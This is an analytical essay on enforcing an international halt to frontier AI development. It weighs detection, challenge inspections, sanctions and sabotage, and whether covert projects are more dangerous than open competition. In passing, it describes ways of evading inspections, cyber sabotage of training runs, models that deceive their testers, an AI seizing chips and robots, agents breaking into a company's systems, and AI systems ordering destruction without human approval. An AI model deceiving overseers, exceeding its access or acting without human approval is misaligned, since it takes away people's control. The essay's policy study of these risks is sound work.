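The record of timely detection for nuclear material is disputed. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the IAEA has ever prevented a diversion in time, and notes that the agency lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals everywhere. But successful deterrence would also leave little evidence, because when a state decides not to divert material, there is no diversion for inspectors to find.

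The clearest failures have involved undeclared sites. The IAEA admitted in its booklet that inspectors had no right to search a country for them, but it expected that intelligence agencies would probably notice any significant one. Iraq's hidden program before 1991 showed that this was too optimistic. In 1993 the agency began a program to get better at checking that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

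### Combining imperfect methods

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of detection methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If three independent methods each catch half of all violators, the probability that a violator escapes all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the methods together catch 87.5% of violators.

Three detection methods together catch fewer violators if the same trick defeats all of them. Customs records, sales records and payment monitoring all depend on somebody buying the chips, so a state that takes chips from its own factory avoids all three. Suppose a fifth of violators can do this. If each method still catches half of all violators, it must catch 62.5% of the others, and the three together catch about 76% of all violators. In the worst case, all three methods catch the same violators, so together they still catch only half.

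Adding a different kind of evidence, such as an informant's report, may therefore help more than another check on purchases. Some methods, such as on-site inspection, work only at known sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison may be fair for a known laboratory, but nobody can station inspectors at a site they haven't found.

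### False alarms

Searches for hidden data centers would flag mostly innocent sites, just as lie detector tests would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose inspectors use power records and satellite images to screen 30,000 data centers, one of which houses a covert project. If the test always detects the real project but also flags 1% of innocent sites, it will flag about 300 innocent sites and one guilty one, so any particular suspect is almost certainly innocent.

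Governments that imposed sanctions based on such a test would nearly always punish the wrong target. The test is still very useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Twenty teams that each visited one site a week could check all the suspects in about 15 weeks, compared with 29 years for all 30,000 data centers. A second remote test with the same error rate would cut the number of innocent suspects to about three, if its errors were independent of the first test's.

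The IAEA's booklet describes a similar approach, in which inspectors checking samples of nuclear material aimed for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5%. The final false-alarm rate was far lower because they investigated each anomaly before drawing a conclusion. Most anomalies came from things like printing errors, measurement errors and broken instruments.

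### Challenge inspections

Challenge inspections could help with a suspected site that its government has never declared, which routine visits can't do. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out rules for these inspections. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its point of entry. The treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accusing country nor the accused country may vote.

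An AI project would have more trouble hiding from a short-notice inspection than some chemical weapons programs would. To empty a site with 10,000 H100s, workers would have to disconnect 1,250 eight-chip servers and drive them somewhere else, perhaps in view of satellites. They would also leave behind a building with far more power and cooling than its supposed purpose required.

However, nobody knows how well such inspections would work, because no state has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. States have asked for less formal missions instead, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) by the OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had neglected to designate the points of entry that inspectors would use.

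A request amounts to a public accusation, which may be one reason for this record. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and a guilty state might look innocent. The treaty also allows the Executive Council to consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. A halt agreement could make inspections less confrontational by giving each side a fixed number per year that it need not justify.

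Governments sometimes use force without first trying an inspection. The United States and its allies bombed Syria on April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target.

### Sanctions

An inspection that confirms a violation deters future cheating only if consequences follow. The IAEA acknowledged in its booklet that detection might not worry a state that expected no effective sanctions. The agency can report a violation to the United Nations and suspend a state's privileges, but it can't force a state to comply. The booklet also described the collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 as not very effective.

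The chemical weapons treaty has similar penalties. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that members can first give a violator a deadline to correct the problem. They can then restrict its rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures against it, or refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, which alone can authorize force under this system. Trapp thinks the treaty's methods worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria's civil war, when geopolitical interests divided its members.

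Syria later lost its voting rights, and Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that it regained them in July 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. By then, chemical weapons experts from that government had told inspectors about a previously undeclared site. According to OPCW (2026), some of the items there might count as chemical weapons. In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Losing Syria's vote had evidently not persuaded Assad to reveal everything, and a state that hoped to build superintelligence would have even less reason to care about losing a vote.

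Economic sanctions would hurt more, but they work slowly. A project that needed only four more months might finish before its government felt much pressure. For a project that far along, other governments would need a way to stop the work itself.

### Sabotage and force

Deterrence by punishment means threatening a cheat with severe penalties, while deterrence by denial means convincing it that the project will fail. Destroying a hidden data center serves both purposes, because the owner loses chips that would be very hard to replace during a halt.

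MIRI researchers expect governments to go this far if their leaders believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. One MIRI researcher imagines such leaders telling another country to accept monitoring or have its AI infrastructure destroyed, even if that country would treat the attack as grounds for retaliation. The researcher calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat of force would make states more willing to prove their innocence, which might reduce the need for attacks.

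This prediction depends on leaders holding a belief that most don't seem to hold now, and the researcher agrees that the political will doesn't exist today. The prediction is more plausible once a halt has begun, because governments would be unlikely to accept a treaty that demanded so much of them unless they took the danger seriously. But some might sign for other reasons, such as slowing a rival, and those governments would be the most likely to cheat and the least willing to risk a war over someone else's cheating.

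*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that doesn't require a halt. It argues that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage should discourage such attempts. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centers.

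Sabotage has some advantages over sanctions. One state can carry it out without a vote at the United Nations, and a cyberattack may delay a project without killing anyone or forcing its owner to respond publicly. But the attacker has to know that the project exists and have some way to reach it, so sabotage works best against open projects. A secret site cut off from the internet would be much harder to sabotage than a famous company's data center, and a project spread over ten sites could survive the loss of one.

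A halt would make it easier for rivals to decide when to act. Without one, they would have to judge whether a lawful project was getting close to dominance, and they could easily disagree. Under a halt with a chip registry, they would only have to establish that a large undeclared cluster existed.

### When the violator has nuclear weapons

The United States and China are the states best able to hide a large project, and both have nuclear weapons. Bombing a data center in either country could start a nuclear war, and a leader might reasonably accept an uncertain danger from AI rather than risk that. A government considering cheating would know this and might not believe a threat to bomb its data centers.

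The other side could instead threaten to resume its own AI development. Its declared chips would far outnumber the hidden ones, so it would have a good chance of overtaking a covert project that was still far from its goal. This threat is more believable than a nuclear one because it is easy to carry out. But carrying it out would end the halt and restart the race, and it would come too late if the covert project had already succeeded. So timely detection matters even more between nuclear powers, because they have fewer acceptable ways to stop a project near completion.

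The evidence would often be ambiguous too. An intelligence agency might have a satellite image of an unusual building, a gap in a company's chip records and one informant, who might be lying, as "Curveball" did about Iraq's biological weapons. Waiting for certainty might give the project time to finish, but attacking too soon might start a war over an ordinary factory. A state wrongly accused of cheating could reduce this danger by letting inspectors in quickly. Refusing would be evidence of cheating, though not proof.

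The two sides could also agree beforehand on what evidence would justify each response. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), a War on the Rocks article, assumes that the parties to an AI monitoring agreement would define serious breaches and their consequences in advance. This might be hard to negotiate, since the IAEA found that states were very reluctant to commit to particular sanctions before a violation happened.

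### Inspections that expose secrets

A state with no covert project may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to confirm compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Inspectors looking for AI chips at a military base might learn how the base communicates or which targets would matter most in a war.

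The chemical weapons treaty lets an inspected country protect secrets unrelated to the treaty and propose alternatives to full access. Chip inspections could perhaps work similarly, because inspectors checking only whether a building contains a large undeclared cluster don't need to read any files. But every covered machine or closed room leaves some doubt. According to Daley, opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which exposes more secrets. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, since software that can detect more violations from the same data can also extract more secrets.

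Daley's main example of such demands comes from the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union had to worry that the inspectors would spy.

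The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections, and the nuclear powers carried out 667 more tests by the end of 1980.

The American negotiators had reason to want more inspections, because three a year might have missed some secret tests. But even a ban with a few undetected violations would probably have prevented most of those 667 tests. Governments negotiating a halt to AI development would face a harder choice, because one successful superintelligence project could matter far more than one secret nuclear test. They would have good reason to insist on enough inspections to catch large projects in time. But demanding the same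 confidence about every cluster of 16 chips could prevent an agreement.

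## Whether secret development would be more dangerous than open competition

The last premise of the objection is that covert projects would do more expected harm than continued open development. People who make the objection often argue only that a secret project would be more dangerous than an open one. That may well be true, but expected harm also depends on how likely each kind of development is. Without a halt, open development would almost certainly continue, while a hidden project might never succeed.

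### What secrecy adds to the danger

Outsiders can't test a model they don't know about. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey on how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk. A covert project could have its own staff check its work, but it would get no independent review like this. It also couldn't publish its safety findings, so other developers wouldn't hear about it if its model learned to deceive its testers.

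Secret development would also leave fewer people able to object. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described a petition in which 1,000 AI company employees said governments should be able to slow AI development. Employees of a covert project who signed such a petition would expose the project and might go to prison. The project would probably also attract people who worry less than most about the dangers of AI.

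A government that broke a halt would probably do so for military advantage, so it might train its models to hack, design weapons and mislead enemies. Those skills would make the models more dangerous if the government lost control of them. If it kept control, the first superintelligence would belong to a government that had already broken a major agreement.

Fear of discovery would also discourage careful testing. If inspectors had a steady 40% chance of finding the project each year, six more months of safety tests would carry a 23% risk of discovery, so the project's leaders might prefer to skip the tests.

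Secrecy could have one safety benefit. A military laboratory may guard its weights better than a company does, which would make it harder for criminals or other states to steal the model.

### What a halt takes away from a secret project

Open competition also makes developers hurry. Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at about six months, so American companies could lose it by spending that long on extra tests. A covert project that believed its rivals had stopped would have less reason to race them, although its staff would still fear inspectors.

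The covert project would also have far less computing power, which should slow the most dangerous period. Many researchers fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster with little human involvement. In a list of open research questions, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a project with a tenth of the computing power would go through this process about six times more slowly, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held down to a hundredth of the computing power, an explosion that would otherwise take one year would take 36, or between 12 and 64 using the ends of the range. That would give inspectors many more chances to find the project and its staff more time to notice problems.

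A halt would also give everyone else time. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that delaying superintelligence would let society prepare and solve more of the problems it creates. Critics of a pause reply that safety researchers learn most by testing the strongest models, which a halt would stop developers from building. Both points seem right, since researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, but some problems may appear only in stronger ones. A covert project could use whatever safety methods the rest of the world published during the halt, if its leaders were willing to take the time to apply them.

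### How likely a hidden project must be to succeed

Three numbers are enough to compare the two risks:

- r is the chance of catastrophe under open development.
- q is the chance that a hidden project reaches superintelligence despite the halt.
- s is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Catastrophe here means something like human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Leaving other risks aside, open development carries a risk of r, and a halt carries a risk of q × s. The objection therefore needs

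q × s > r, or equivalently q > r / s.

If r is 20% and s is 60%, a secret project that succeeded would be three times as dangerous as the open race. The halt is still safer unless q exceeds one third. The table shows how that threshold changes with other estimates.

| Risk under open development (r) | Risk if a hidden project succeeds (s) | The objection holds if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 33% |
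| 2% | 60% | 3.3% |
| 2% | 6% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who puts r at 2% and s at 60% should oppose the halt if a hidden project has even a 4% chance of success. This is probably the strongest version of the objection, but it requires an explanation of why secrecy would make superintelligence thirty times as dangerous. A person who puts r at 2% presumably thinks AI is fairly easy to control. If so, a hidden project should be able to control it too, and s might be closer to 6%, which brings the threshold back to one third. The large gap makes more sense if the main fear is that a dictator will use an obedient superintelligence to rule the world, because solving the control problem wouldn't remove that danger.

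People who think the open race will probably end in catastrophe have much less reason to accept the objection. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that developers will most likely lose control of AI if they race, and that other people put the risk at only 10%. If the chance of catastrophe in an open race (r) is above 50%, the chance of a successful covert project (q) must also be above 50% for the objection to hold, even if such a project would always be catastrophic.

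The probability q covers the whole halt. If hidden projects have a 2% chance of success each year, their chance over 20 years is about 33%, so a halt could be safer than open development for a long time before hidden projects made it more dangerous. A government can also reduce q by improving inspections, and it can end the halt if it finds a safe way to build superintelligence.

Any value for q is largely guesswork, since it combines the chance that someone starts a project, the chance that it stays hidden and the chance that it can build superintelligence with what it has. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader guessed that espionage would uncover a covert project more than 70% of the time in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. If that is right, q for a single project would be at most 30%, even if an undetected project always succeeded. With q at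 30% and s at 60%, the risk would be 18%, slightly less than an r of 20%. But two such projects, with independent chances of detection, would raise q to 51% and the risk to about 31%, so whether secret development is more dangerous than open competition can depend on how many states try it.

### How open development is today

Much of the open race is already fairly secret, which weakens the objection that secret development would be more dangerous. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. The company's February risk report also relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared only some of this non-public evidence with METR.

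The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release. Outsiders can test these stronger models only if the developer invites them, whereas they can test a released model as soon as it goes on sale. Even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo complained in early August that the company was giving the public only a few details at a time. METR published a brief independent investigation later that month.

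These companies are still much more open than a covert project would be. METR could publicly criticize Anthropic's report, and the company's location and leaders are publicly known. A court can order a known company to hand over documents, and its employees can resign and explain why. But anyone who thinks secrecy makes AI much more dangerous should also raise their estimate of r, because some of that danger already exists.

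Open development may become more secret before it reaches superintelligence. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* notes that a small number of people already lead frontier development, and warns that company chiefs or government officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds. Open competition might then end as a covert project would, with a few people controlling a superintelligence the public had never seen. A fair comparison would therefore be between secret development and open development as it would be just before superintelligence, when governments and companies would have the most to hide.

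### A hidden project in a world with fewer chips

The danger from a covert project also depends on how much computing power everyone else has. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why its governments don't dismantle the chip supply chain by destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines, and by dispersing the teams that know how to build them. The reader expected that anyone restarting the race would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again.

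One *AI 2040* author said that dismantling most legal computing might be as good as the scenario's own plan or better, but that it would make a covert project more valuable. In the scenario, legal computing keeps growing, so 100,000 hidden chips would be a tiny fraction of the total and bring little strategic advantage. If governments had dismantled most legal computing, the same chips might be the most powerful AI cluster in the world.

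In one imagined scenario of how a pause could go wrong, people have learned by 2040 to live with far fewer computers, and negotiations over restarting AI development are making no progress. Meanwhile, a covert project has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years. The scenario's author stressed that the outcome wasn't obvious either way.

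The reader made several good points in reply. If both governments were afraid enough of AI to destroy their own chip industries, they might not want a covert project. The project's chips would wear out, possibly within about five years, and be hard to replace. A secret superintelligence would also have much less to take over. In *AI 2040* it could try to seize part of a huge stock of legal chips and robots, but in a world without them it would have to build factories and machines that others would probably notice.

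Another participant disputed the point about fear. Two governments that both think AI is dangerous may agree on a stricter limit, but each could still gain power by secretly exceeding it slightly. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by cheating. That is true, but relying on it would be risky when a single violation could succeed.

Dismantling legal computing makes a hidden project stronger relative to everyone else without giving it more chips. How much this matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. A government that wants to dominate its rivals benefits from their weakness. If the danger is that the project loses control of its own AI, fewer legal chips and robots could make the damage easier to contain, although the defenders would also have weaker AI to help them.

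### A faster race if the agreement fails

Maintaining a large supply of legal computing power creates a different danger, which Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. *AI 2040* restrains software while letting the world build many more chips. If the agreement later collapsed, developers could use all those chips to race for superintelligence. Davidson compares the chips to dry tinder because they would make that race faster.

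In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) or less than a day in 2040 (around 600 times faster). A cheat could also use research methods that companies had published but the authorities had banned. The faster the race could be, the more tempted each side would be to start first.

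These speeds are probably too high. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that more chips can't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. Kokotajlo roughly estimated in the Lawfare interview that a hundredfold increase in computing would make progress about ten times faster. At that rate, a year's progress would still take only about five weeks, leaving governments very little time to respond.

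This danger adds a term to the comparison. Let b be the chance that the halt collapses into an open race before a hidden project succeeds, and let r′ be the chance of catastrophe in that race. The total risk under the halt is then

q × s + b × r′.

If b is 50% and r′ is 20%, the possible collapse alone adds 10 percentage points of risk. With r at 20% and s at 60%, q now has to exceed only one sixth for the objection to hold. If the stored chips raised r′ to 40%, the collapse would add 20 points, and the halt would be no safer than open development even if no hidden project succeeded. Davidson notes that the added danger matters little to someone who thinks the open race will almost certainly be fatal, but could matter a great deal to someone who puts that risk at 10%.

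The scenario already addresses this problem by proposing that the United States put its new data centers in Mongolia and China put its own in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy or seize the other's. The new data centers would also have kill switches that both governments could use. Kokotajlo describes this as a fail-safe that would return both sides to roughly the chips they had when the agreement began, with less risk of a full-scale war.

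Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors might need days to detect cheating, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over, and the cheating country might have disabled the switches or sent troops to defend its data centers. Davidson worries most that leaders would refuse to act. If the United States cheated, China could respond only by starting the mutual destruction of data centers, which would also have to include the chip factories and robots that by then made up most of both economies. Davidson suggests that AI systems could order the destruction without human approval, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of the world's industry.

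Davidson leans toward freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. This would leave fewer chips for a sudden race, and governments could add more later if needed, which would be much easier than persuading countries to destroy chips they already had. But Davidson concedes that new software is likely to leak to covert projects, and is unsure which approach is safer. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on adding chips, partly because of such leaks. It has also called for work on a version of the plan that mainly limits computing, partly because those limits would be easier to enforce.

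How far Davidson's criticism applies to an indefinite halt depends on whether chip production continues. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion argued that decades of better and cheaper chips could make the race after a halt so fast that the halt did more harm than good. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, *AI 2040* does not recommend an indefinite shutdown, on the expectation that it would be unstable. MIRI's Nate Soares still prefers a shutdown because he expects people who work on the control problem with AI's help to reach wrong answers and press ahead.

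The MIRI draft's research restrictions would reduce the leaks that worry Davidson and slow some of the growth in computing power. But companies would keep their monitored chips, which could be used in a race if the agreement failed. Governments could reduce that danger by capping the number of new chips, but any hidden chips would then make up a larger share of the world's supply.
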